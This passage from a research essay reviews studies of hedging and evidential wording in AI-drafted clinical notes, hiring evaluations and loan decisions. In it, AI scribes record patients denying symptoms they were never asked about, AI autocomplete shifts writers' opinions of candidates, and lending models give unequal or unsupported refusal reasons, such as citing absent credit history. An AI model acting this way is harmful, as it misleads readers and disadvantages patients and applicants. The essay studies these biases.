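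*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of verb can matter. The researchers wrote five scenes in which a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician talk through an interpreter, and planted 20 interpreting mistakes. Medical students acted out the scenes, and two commercial AI scribes wrote notes from the recordings in August 2025.

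In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. One scribe wrote that he "denies black stools or bright red blood in the stool", and the other wrote that he "reported not having" either. Nobody had asked him about black stools in a language he understood, yet both notes record him as saying he had none. If a doctor later finds that he has been bleeding, the record will make him look like an unreliable source on his own symptoms.

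The scribes also differed in how they recorded symptoms. After the interpreter changed a child's itchy throat to a burning one, the first scribe wrote that he "has a burning sensation", while the second wrote that the patient "reported" one. Neither choice is necessarily unfair. A scribe that writes "reported" about everybody adds evidentials without creating a certainty gap, and might even narrow the gap Lee and colleagues found in clinicians' own notes.

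Of the 20 interpreting mistakes, 11 reached one scribe's notes and 12 reached the other's. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the scribes may give the clinician's words more weight, or may handle English better than Spanish. The study has no comparison group of patients without interpreters, but only patients who need an interpreter face this kind of error.

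### Speech that the software mishears

Researchers usually measure transcription by its word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words that the software replaced, dropped and added, and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. The rate treats all words alike. If a patient says "I don't have pain at night" and the software drops "don't", the rate is only 17%, but the meaning has reversed.

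*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared speech-recognition programs on recordings of nurses' home visits in New York. Amazon's general program had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Its medical program had rates of 54% and 37%. The open-source program Whisper had higher error rates for both groups, at 75% and 72%, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

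Zolnoori and colleagues recorded 35 Black and White patients but compared 860 stretches of speech from only ten of them, five from each group. One or two people who were hard to understand could therefore account for much of the gap. The direction of the gap is probably right, though, because earlier research on commercial programs also found much higher error rates for Black speakers.

Some errors could change what a note says about a patient's beliefs. Amazon's general program transcribed too few negations, mainly for Black patients, while its medical program tended to add them. Both programs had trouble with words that express uncertainty. If a patient says "I think it was Tuesday" and the software omits "I think", the note may give the date as certain, and the patient may later seem to contradict themselves. Short replies were the hardest to transcribe. The general program's average error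 rate was 86% for remarks of under five words, mostly because it attributed them to the wrong speaker. This is a serious problem in medical visits, where many answers are just "yes" or "no".

Differences in transcript accuracy between speakers don't always carry over into the note. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that Whisper made significantly more errors on clinical text spoken by non-native speakers, but that GPT-4o could recover the lost accuracy by correcting the transcripts. A model can often use context to correct "coffee" to "cough", but context is less helpful when the missing word is "not".

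### Tests of complete scribes

Tests of complete scribes have found less difference between accents than the transcription studies might suggest. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* describes a test of one scribe on simulated consultations in seven accents, with the same dialogue in each accent. Neither the patient's accent nor the doctor's significantly affected the number of errors, most of which were omissions. The test used only five scenarios, so it could have missed a modest difference. In recordings of people with speech impairments, the scribe recognized almost every word from speakers with a cleft palate but far fewer from speakers with a phonological impairment, which disrupts the pattern of speech sounds.

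Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with human clinicians on five simulated visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every visit. Their lead was about 3 points out of 50 in the two visits with accented speech. According to the scores in EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, it was 5.6 points in the visit with no accents, masks or background noise, and 23.5 points in the noisy one. The visits differed in other ways too, so these scores can't isolate the effect of an accent, but they give no sign that accents were the scribes' main difficulty.

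AI scribes may perform worse when patients switch languages. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were of lower quality when patients changed language during the visit, but found no difference by patients' age, background or education. There is little other evidence on this, because most published evaluations involve English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, as *Beyond Time Saved* points out.

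No published study seems to have tested whether a complete ambient scribe performs differently by patients' race, or counted whether one writes "reports", "claims" or "denies" more often about some groups. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that scribes' errors affect some patients more than others, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illness, and call for audits like the safety monitoring of medicines already on sale. Such audits would have to examine wording as well as errors. A scribe could transcribe two patients' speech accurately and still write that one "has chest pain" and the other "claims to have chest pain". A reviewer checking only for omissions and invented facts might pass both notes.

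## What changes when a person edits or completes the draft

A clinician, manager or referee should read an AI draft before signing it, and can change any of the wording. Their edits could remove unequal expressions of doubt, leave them in or add more. The draft can also change what its reader thinks of the person it describes, so the reader may find nothing to correct.

The best evidence on editing comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose outpatient clinics began trying two commercial ambient scribes in late 2023. The clinics kept both the drafts and the signed notes, so researchers can see which words clinicians changed. Two studies from 2026 use largely the same notes and share most of their authors, so they are not independent. Both leave out about a third of the drafted sections, mostly because the signed version was empty, so they provide little evidence about drafts that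 clinicians rejected outright.

### Hedges that clinicians add

Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 drafted sections with their signed versions. A program paired each draft sentence with a similar sentence in the signed note and picked out the words that differed. If a clinician changed "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection", the program would find a hedge only in the signed version.

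| Hedging in the replaced words | Sections |
|---|---|
| Neither before nor after the edit | 52,920 |
| Only after | 4,803 |
| Only before | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

Clinicians introduced hedging about one and a half times as often as they removed it. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 Irvine clinicians explain why they make such edits. One reported saying "possibly" during a visit, but the scribe wrote the diagnosis "as if it's definitive". Another writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. Both hedges concern the clinician's own inference and don't cast doubt on the patient.

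Few of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes change how certain a statement is. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders classified 713 edits from 200 Irvine notes. Only 29 (4.1%) changed the level of certainty, for example by turning "due to" into "likely due to". Changes to tests, symptoms, medication and diagnoses were all far more common.

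### More doubt or just more words

Clinicians' replacements were also longer than the text they replaced, averaging 5.45 words per section instead of 3.8. The fair comparison is therefore the rate. The replaced text contained 6,990 hedges before editing and 10,381 after, which gives

$$\frac{6{,}990}{62{,}811 \times 3.8} \approx \frac{29.3}{1{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10{,}381}{62{,}811 \times 5.45} \approx \frac{30.3}{1{,}000}$$

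The clinicians' versions had 49% more hedges than the drafts but also 43% more words, so the rate of hedging barely changed. Among the 9,891 sections with a hedge in either version, the rate fell slightly, from about 55 to 53 hedges per 1,000 words.

The extra hedges still matter, because readers will take "likely has viral infection" differently from "has viral infection" however long the sentence is. But the result doesn't show that clinicians are generally more doubtful than the scribes. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many hedges were in the 216,199 draft sentences that clinicians deleted, which outnumber the 165,939 they inserted. Without that count, the published figures don't show how much hedging the notes gained or lost overall.

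Zhou and colleagues also scored 3,440 sections as more uncertain after editing and 2,516 as more certain. Length affects this result too. Their list has 386 terms for greater uncertainty and only 46 for greater certainty, so added text tends to score as more uncertain.

The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", lowers the confidence expressed but probably counts as no change, because the scoring records only a term's direction, not its strength. Several of the next most common swaps, such as "or" to "if", look like ordinary grammatical changes.

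### Words that question the patient

For *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, the Irvine team searched 66,297 pairs of drafted and signed sections for 251 stigmatizing terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafted sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Clinicians added stigmatizing terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all such terms from 2,371.

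Length explains little of the increase here. The average section grew only from 205.4 to 209.5 words, while the number of terms rose from 19,877 to 23,116. The rate per 1,000 words rose 14%, from about 1.46 to 1.66.

The list is flawed because its most frequent term, "control", is usually harmless, as in "blood pressure control". It makes up more than a third of the matches in the drafts. Clinicians' edits reduced its use, so counting it understates the increase in the other terms. Without "control", the rate rises 27%, from about 0.95 to 1.20 per 1,000 words.

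| Term | Drafts | Signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| Believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| Unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| Declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| States | 360 | 1,674 |
| Apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| Refused | 38 or fewer | 167 |

"States" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of the net increase. "States" may be just a convention, but that is harder to argue for "apparently". If a doctor writes that a patient "apparently fell on Tuesday", the next reader will understand that the doctor doesn't vouch for the fall, though the doctor may only mean that someone else reported it. The scribes hardly ever used the word, but clinicians' edits added it 853 times. Words that openly questioned a patient's reliability were rare, with edits adding "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

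Much of this wording probably comes from habit. Clinicians learn that a note shouldn't read like a transcript, and Guo and colleagues found them replacing "she's doing okay" with "patient reports stable condition". One interviewed clinician complained that a scribe writes "black stool" where it should write "patient denies melena" (melena is the medical term for black stool). Both changes add a verb, "reports" or "denies", that marks the patient as the source of the information.

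Some edits remove a word that expresses doubt and, with it, the patient's opinion. Clinicians deleted or reworded remarks such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". The next doctor may then no longer know what the patient thought was wrong, even though losing "believes" looks like an improvement in a count of such words.

### The comparison that is missing

Neither Irvine study compares patients by race, sex, age or any other characteristic. They show that clinicians add "apparently" to notes, but not whether they add it more often for some groups. The gap between two groups in the signed notes has two parts:

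$$G_{\text{signed}} = G_{\text{draft}} + G_{\text{edits}}$$

Suppose scribes use "states" and "apparently" 3 times per 100,000 words for both Black and White patients, and clinicians' edits add 20 more uses per 100,000 words for Black patients and 15 more for White patients. The signed notes would then have a gap of 5 per 100,000 words that an audit of the drafts would miss. Edits could also cancel a gap in the scribes' drafts.

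Edits may introduce a racial gap in certainty language. Beach and colleagues found that clinicians more often undermined Black patients' credibility in notes they wrote themselves. A clinician who brings the same habits to editing would add more doubt to drafts about Black patients.

Scribes might still reduce the problem overall, since signed notes could contain more doubt than the drafts but less than clinicians used to write on their own. *Beyond Time Saved* asks whether scribes amplify, weaken or shift the disparities already present in medical notes. The Irvine studies can't show this because they include no notes written without a scribe.

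A fair comparison would also have to account for medical specialty. By Zhou and colleagues' score, edits that affected hedging made notes more uncertain on average in obstetrics and gynecology (0.15) and more certain in urology (−0.14). Women make up nearly all obstetrics and gynecology patients and probably a minority of urology patients. Pooling notes across specialties could therefore make clinicians appear to hedge more about women, even if every doctor edited men's and women's notes the same way.

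### Suggestions that change the writer

The draft can also influence the person. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favored one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without AI, and more likely to say they believed it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which people's attitudes also moved toward the position the assistant favored.

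Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested whether AI suggestions could also change opinions of a job candidate. They recruited 672 people online to read two résumés for a financial analyst post, one from Jennifer and one from John, with matching qualifications but different hobbies. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, using an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-4o.

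The suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, each participant received one of three kinds: neutral ("learns from feedback"), warm ("makes others feel included") or competent ("decisive under pressure"). Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters little here because the researchers chose what it would suggest.

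The suggestions strongly affected the wording. Compared with neutral suggestions, those that portrayed Jennifer as competent added roughly five words about competence to a typical evaluation of her and removed roughly three about warmth. Participants then said what they would pay each candidate, whom they would hire and whom they would enjoy working with. Each group had about 220 people.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Jennifer's pay | John's pay | Gap | Would hire Jennifer | Would enjoy working with Jennifer more |
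|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% | 149 people |
| Warm | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% | 158 people |
| Competent | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% | 126 people |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the competent suggestions eliminated the salary gap. The gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one (*p* = 0.278), where it was still $356. They tested each gap separately and did not test whether the competent suggestions had reduced it. Their published figures imply a p-value of about 0.16 for the reduction relative to the neutral group, so the narrowing could be due to chance. Half of the narrowing came from lower offers to John, whose suggestions were the same in every group.

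The small differences in hiring were not significant (*p* = 0.488). Liu and colleagues suggest that participants could pay Jennifer more without taking anything from John, whereas hiring her meant rejecting him.

The clearest harm was to Jennifer's likeability. Fewer people chose her as the more enjoyable colleague after competent suggestions than after neutral ones (*p* = 0.038). Liu and colleagues see a possible backlash against a woman who doesn't fit the stereotype, but a simpler explanation is the wording of the suggestions. When a participant began a critical sentence, the tool offered critical endings, and in the competent group these included "less approachable in group settings" and "sometimes slow to build rapport". Participants could still see their evaluations while rating the candidates, so some may have found Jennifer less likeable because their own evaluations included such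 criticisms.

The study measured words about competence and warmth, not hedges. Some of the critical phrases in the warm group, such as "hesitant to take the lead", would count as doubt raisers in a reference letter, but the study didn't test their effect separately. Everyone wrote with suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether AI help made people more or less biased than they would have been without it.

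### Human review as a safeguard

Human review works well against some kinds of error. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

Unequal certainty may be even harder to notice, because each draft can be accurate on its own. A referee who reads "Maria might run a ward well" doesn't see the letter the model would have written about Daniel from the same facts. A gap as small as the one Madera and colleagues found in human-written letters would be hard to spot by reading one letter at a time.

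Participants in Liu and colleagues' study saw their two evaluations side by side and were invited to make final changes, but their descriptions of Jennifer still followed the suggestions. They had accepted about three quarters of the suggestions they saw and edited only about a tenth of those, and most seemed unaware that the tool was influencing them. These results are discouraging, but the study did not test trained reviewers. The participants were not professional recruiters, no longer had the résumés in front of them while they wrote, and had not been told to look for bias.

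Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that suggestions can nudge people's views even when people ignore them. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between how many suggestions people accepted and how they judged Jennifer. This fits the report, but the effects may also have been too small to detect.

Reviewers differ widely in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median edit to 960 AI-drafted notes changed 9.0% of the words, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Light editing doesn't prove careless review, since a physician can read a note closely and find nothing to change. But if an AI scribe wrote "claims" more often about some patients, their chance of having it corrected would depend heavily on which doctor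 they saw.

Knowing that a machine wrote the draft can make editing shallower. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that when editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract was AI-written, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by 16.1 percentage points, while the share that substituted words rose by 18.8 points. Substituting words can fix a hedge, by changing "might" to "will", but it can't restore an achievement that the draft left out. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of audio descriptions for video, found that even good drafts could lead editors to miss subtle inaccuracies or keep the original wording.

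Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A manager has less basis than a radiologist for rejecting a suggestion, because a mammogram has a correct reading that an expert can defend, while there is no correct number of times to call an employee "supportive".

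*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduced how much of an AI system's bias people absorbed while classifying fictional tissue samples. A general warning about errors might help less with a performance review in which every sentence is true.

The reviewer's prior knowledge probably matters most in catching these errors. A doctor who said "possibly" an hour ago can see that the scribe dropped it, and a manager who wrote the notes can see that three client renewals are missing from the review. An official who knows Mrs Smith only through a summary of her file would have to read the file itself to discover that "despite her limitations" stands for poor mobility and no care package, and the summary was meant to make that reading unnecessary.

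## Credit narratives and reasons for refusing a loan

A credit narrative, which banks usually call a credit memo, is a lender's written account of whether a borrower is able and willing to repay a loan. A loan committee often knows the borrower only through this document, which someone else wrote. *From origination to closing*, an article on commercial property loans by the software company Smart Capital Center, lists the usual contents as financial analysis, risks and "mitigants", the facts that offset those risks.

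Refused applicants don't normally see the memo, which an analyst writes to help colleagues decide. In the United States, the lender sends them an adverse action notice, a short statement of the main reasons for the refusal. The notice is meant to let the applicant fix or dispute the problem.

### The same figures in two drafts

Suppose Maria and Daniel each own a bakery and apply for the same loan. Each has earned about $6,000 a month for three years, and never less than $5,700. Each made one late payment, in the month when a flood closed the shop. With the new loan, each would owe $2,640 a month, or 44% of income. The bank's guideline is 43%, but the committee can make exceptions. An AI might draft the two memos like this:

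| Subject | Draft about Daniel | Draft about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Income | "Income is stable at about $6,000 a month." | "Income appears stable at about $6,000 a month." |
| Late payment | "He paid late once, when a flood closed the shop." | "She paid late once, which she attributes to a flood." |
| Debt | "Payments of 44% of income are affordable." | "Payments of 44% of income may be affordable." |

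Both drafts have the figures right, but Maria's contains two hedges and an evidential, "attributes", and each weakens a point in her favor. Three years of accounts show her income has been stable, so "appears" expresses a doubt that the file doesn't support. A hedge would be fairer in a prediction that her income will stay stable.

As in performance reviews, some hedges help the person described. "Sales may fall in winter" softens a risk, while "her savings may cover the winter" weakens a factor that offsets the risk, so the two kinds should be counted separately.

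### What loan officers write

Small businesses often lack reliable accounts, so a loan officer may visit the borrower and write an assessment. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, studied these assessments for 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank made in 2008 and 2009. The officers judged character as well as finances, and one described a borrower as honest, with "no bad habits". *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) quotes another officer's praise for a borrower's "composed and gracious demeanour", which an underwriter can't check the way they can check a bank balance.

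Wu and colleagues had the February 2023 version of ChatGPT rewrite each assessment as a list of factors supporting repayment and factors that could lead to default. Their printed examples show how a rewrite can change the certainty of a statement. One officer wrote that a borrower's late card payments were "caused by his being busy with work". ChatGPT attributed this explanation to the borrower, writing that "the borrower indicates" he is usually busy with work.

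In another assessment, the officer had deliberately valued a borrower's stock on the low side. ChatGPT listed this as a possible cause of default because the stock might turn out to be worth too little. This reasoning is wrong, because a low estimate makes a shortfall less likely.

ChatGPT's lists also use "may" repeatedly. The request for possible problems with every borrower, even those with a clean record, encouraged this wording. The printed texts are translations from Chinese, so the exact hedges in the originals are uncertain. Wu and colleagues compared borrowers who defaulted with those who repaid, so their comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT treated any demographic group differently.

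The best evidence of bias among loan officers concerns their decisions. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025), 720 Egyptian loan officers judged past applications with randomly assigned names. They approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. The gap was concentrated among weak applications, such as those with low credit scores, and Jung interprets it as generosity toward men. If officers write the way they decide, they might express extra confidence in men with weak applications, which a count of hedges about women could miss.

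### Whether banks use AI for credit memos

Some banks use AI to produce credit memos, but the public evidence comes mostly from companies that sell the tools. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026) describes an unnamed international bank based in Europe whose credit-risk team produces memos with AI. FF News' *Vine Introduces AI Assistant to Strengthen Speed and Accuracy* (2026) announces a tool that helps banks and credit unions prepare credit memos, which shows that the product exists but not how many lenders use it.

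Other accounts suggest AI-drafted memos are not yet the norm. Smart Capital Center, which has an interest in promoting automation, writes that most lenders still prepare their memos largely by hand. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), an accounting adviser says banks use AI mainly for routine work on loan files, such as updating credit scores and collateral values.

### Experiments on lending decisions

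In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models recommend different mortgage terms for Black and White applicants. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying the credit score (three values) and the applicant's race (two), for a total of 6,000 requests. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, had to answer each request with two numbers, one for the yes-or-no decision and one for the interest rate, so the experiment couldn't have detected a difference in wording.

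Further tests replaced the stated race with a name, or with the city in the applicant's state that had the highest or lowest share of Black residents.

| Signal of race | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Name | 1.3 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |
| City | Not significant | 0.06 percentage points |

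The stated-race gap was larger for riskier applications, reaching 13.3 percentage points for approvals at a credit score of about 654. Jung also found the gap concentrated among weak applications, which makes sense if a strong application leaves little room for judgment. Differences in wording, if they exist, may also be easiest to find in borderline cases like Maria's.

Bowen and colleagues then added an instruction to "use no bias". It eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

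More recent evidence suggests that names alone may have little effect. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no bias in open-weight models' mortgage decisions when applications differed only in racially associated names, although the models still represented race internally. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models and also found no significant difference in lending.

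Two other studies come closer to measuring certainty. One of them, *MASCA* (2025), tested a credit-assessment system made of several language-model agents on 115 applications. Switching the applicant from male to female changed the outcome in 14 cases, and approved loans for women had lower confidence scores. These scores don't measure wording, so the written reasons could still have been worded with equal certainty for men and women.

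*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) quotes some of a model's reasoning about a $3,064 loan to an applicant with a credit score of 584. When the application was in flawless English, the model was "cautiously inclined to approve". When the researchers added grammatical errors but kept the finances the same, the model refused the loan and called the score "simply too low". The hedge appears in the approval and the booster in the refusal, so counting hedges alone would suggest that the successful applicant was treated worse. This is only one selected pair, but the pattern could harm people applying in a second language.

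### Reasons and explanations for a refusal

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons that models give as well as their decisions. The study used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once with its real neighborhood data and once with data from a mostly White neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. A model that refused the loan had to choose from nine standard reasons, including "credit history", "collateral" and "other".

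Three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version more often. The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among the 78 applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York that it refused both times, it gave "other" as the reason for about 40 of the real versions (51.3%) and about 6 of the White-neighborhood versions (7.7%). That sample is small, but "other" was significantly more common for minority neighborhoods in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

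Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a finance-specialized model, cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in 7 of the 15 combinations. The researchers had given it no credit history for anyone, so it had no evidence for the problem it cited.

These results show that a model can explain its decisions unequally to two groups even when it treats them almost equally in the decisions themselves. They don't measure a certainty gap, because "other" is vague rather than tentative. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that human lenders gave "other" as a reason more often to applicants of color than to comparable White applicants.

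Telling the models to be fair and comply with the law made this problem worse. Across all four models, the number of combinations with a significant excess of "other" for minority neighborhoods rose from 20 of 60 to 35. Bowen and colleagues had more success with their instruction, but they tested different models and never asked for reasons. Agarwal and colleagues used a chat format that the models weren't trained on, which may have affected how the models followed instructions.

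*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examines full prose explanations. The researchers trained a conventional scoring program on German loan records from the 1970s and calculated how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the predicted risk. Five language models then explained why 100 applicants were refused, using the three most influential facts for each applicant.

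GPT-4o-mini identified the most influential fact correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. It ranked the checking account first for every applicant, which was correct less often for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made far fewer errors and showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured tone by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by their total. On this scale from −1 to 1, Ministral-14b's explanations averaged 0.03 for women's financial profiles and 0.12 for men's, even when every applicant was labeled male. The gap therefore came from the financial details rather than the label. This measure can't detect hedging, since "income is stable" and "income appears stable" would get the same score.

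No published study seems to have compared hedging by group in AI-written credit narratives, whether in memos or in explanations to applicants. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) is the closest study, and it examined messages about climate change that three models wrote for different audiences. Messages aimed at men and younger people tended to be more assertive and less hedged than those aimed at women and older people. This result is more relevant to refusal notices than to memos because notices also address a particular person, but models may write differently about loans than about the climate.

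### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards. An unexplained "other" comes close to breaking this rule, whereas "debt payments too high for income" gives the applicant a specific reason to check.

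In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed other parts of the regulation. Its *Final Rule* (2026), effective July 21, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended that. The bureau now holds that ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau has never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree with the bureau.

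The change affects some kinds of unequal wording more than others. ECOA still prohibits a lender from treating Maria worse because she is a woman. But a model might hedge more about everyone whose application contains grammatical errors, and most of those applicants might be immigrants. Before the change, a challenge to that practice would probably have relied on disparate impact. Mortgage applicants may have another route through the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

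None of these rules requires the bank to send Maria her credit memo. Suppose the committee makes an exception for Daniel, whose income "is stable", and refuses Maria, whose income "appears stable". The reason given in her notice is that her debt payments are too high for her income. That reason is specific and true, since 44% exceeds the guideline, so the notice could satisfy Regulation B. If the committee actually refused her because it doubted her income would last, the notice should give that reason instead. But Maria can't tell what concerned the committee, or that Daniel got a loan with the same 44%.

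## How human and AI readers respond to expressed doubt

Using words like "may" or "claims" more for some people than for others does harm only if it changes what a reader thinks or does. Researchers can test this by giving different readers the same facts in different words and comparing their ratings or decisions.

The results need careful interpretation. Marking a candidate down because a well-informed referee expressed doubt may be sensible, but it is a mistake if a model added the hedge without evidence.

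### One altered statement in a letter

For their second study, Madera and colleagues recruited 305 professors at American universities, 43% of them psychologists and the rest from fields such as engineering and business. Each read a one-page letter recommending "AA" for an assistant professorship at a research university. The letters differed only in AA's gender and in one statement just after the opening paragraph. The professors then rated AA's research and teaching ability from 1 to 7.

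The neutral statement was that AA would be "a solid independent researcher", and the negative statement was that AA "does not have the skills to be the best researcher" the reader has ever seen. The hedged statement began "I am uncertain that AA has the potential" to become one of the best. The faint praise was that AA was "better than average", and the irrelevant statement was that AA was "an avid skier".

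| Statement in the letter | Research rating | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Irrelevant information | 3.96 | 4.86 |
| Faint praise | 3.52 | 4.66 |
| Hedging | 3.43 | 4.87 |
| Negativity | 2.89 | 5.02 |

Madera and colleagues report that negativity and hedging significantly lowered research ratings, while faint praise and irrelevant information did not. Teaching ratings did not differ significantly, so the professors seem to have let doubt about research affect only their research ratings.

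The result for negativity is convincing. The negative statement lowered AA's score by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations. But it describes a limit to AA's skills, so it differs from the neutral statement in more than certainty.

The evidence on hedging is weaker than the paper suggests. The AA score was 0.35 points lower with hedging, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The published averages, spreads and group sizes give a p-value of about 0.12 for that difference, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also reports that hedging scored significantly lower than faint praise, but the two differ by only 0.09 points. The published group sizes add up to 281 rather than 305, but 24 more professors wouldn't change these results much. The hedge tested was also a strong one, because "I am uncertain" expresses far more doubt than "she might do well".

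Madera and colleagues conclude that doubt hurts men and women equally. Hedging lowered the man's research rating by 0.66 points and the woman's by 0.09, but only about 25 professors read each version, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that readers penalize a woman more for the same doubt. On this evidence, women are at a disadvantage only if referees express doubt about them more often.

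If these effects held for the letters in the first study, where hedging and negativity were each four or five percentage points more common for women, the extra doubt would lower women's research ratings by only about 0.05 points out of 7 on average. Nearly all of that loss would fall on the few women whose letters contained that doubt. The professors also had no CV or rival candidates to consider, and they gave ratings rather than choosing whom to interview.

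### Two notes about one patient

Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues tested whether one clinician's wording affects the next clinician in *Do Words Matter?* (2018). More than 400 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) took part, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018). Each was randomly assigned to read either a neutral or a stigmatizing simulated note about a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain.

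AHRQ PSNet's *Do words matter?* (2018), a US government summary, reports that readers of the neutral note saw the patient more positively and treated the pain more aggressively. *Words Matter*, which describes an antibias workshop for health workers, adds that readers of the stigmatizing note were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. Residents' attitude scores averaged 18.7 after the stigmatizing note and 23.0 after the neutral one, according to HCPLive's *Stigmatizing language in medical records affects future treatment*.

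An article from CPSO, Ontario's medical regulator, reports that even trainees who recognized the wording as stigmatizing tended to think worse of the patient and treat the pain less aggressively. Safeguards that rely on a reader spotting loaded words may therefore not work well.

This experiment is stronger evidence that wording can affect treatment than the professors' ratings are, although the patient was fictional. Because it compared whole notes, it can't show how much harm one use of the word "claims" would do.

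### Nine models reading the same patients

In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, who both worked on the 2018 experiment, designed the patient notes.

The notes covered four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (widespread pain). For each condition, the researchers wrote a neutral note and then reworded between 1 and 21 passages to doubt, blame or malign the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They produced 15 wordings for each condition and 128 versions of each wording that varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, so each model read 1,920 notes per condition. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so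 their notes varied sexual orientation instead of race.

The model then chose one of four plans. For the obese patient with knee pain, it could continue the current treatment (0 points), order an MRI (50), refer him to a surgeon (50), or order the MRI and refer him (100).

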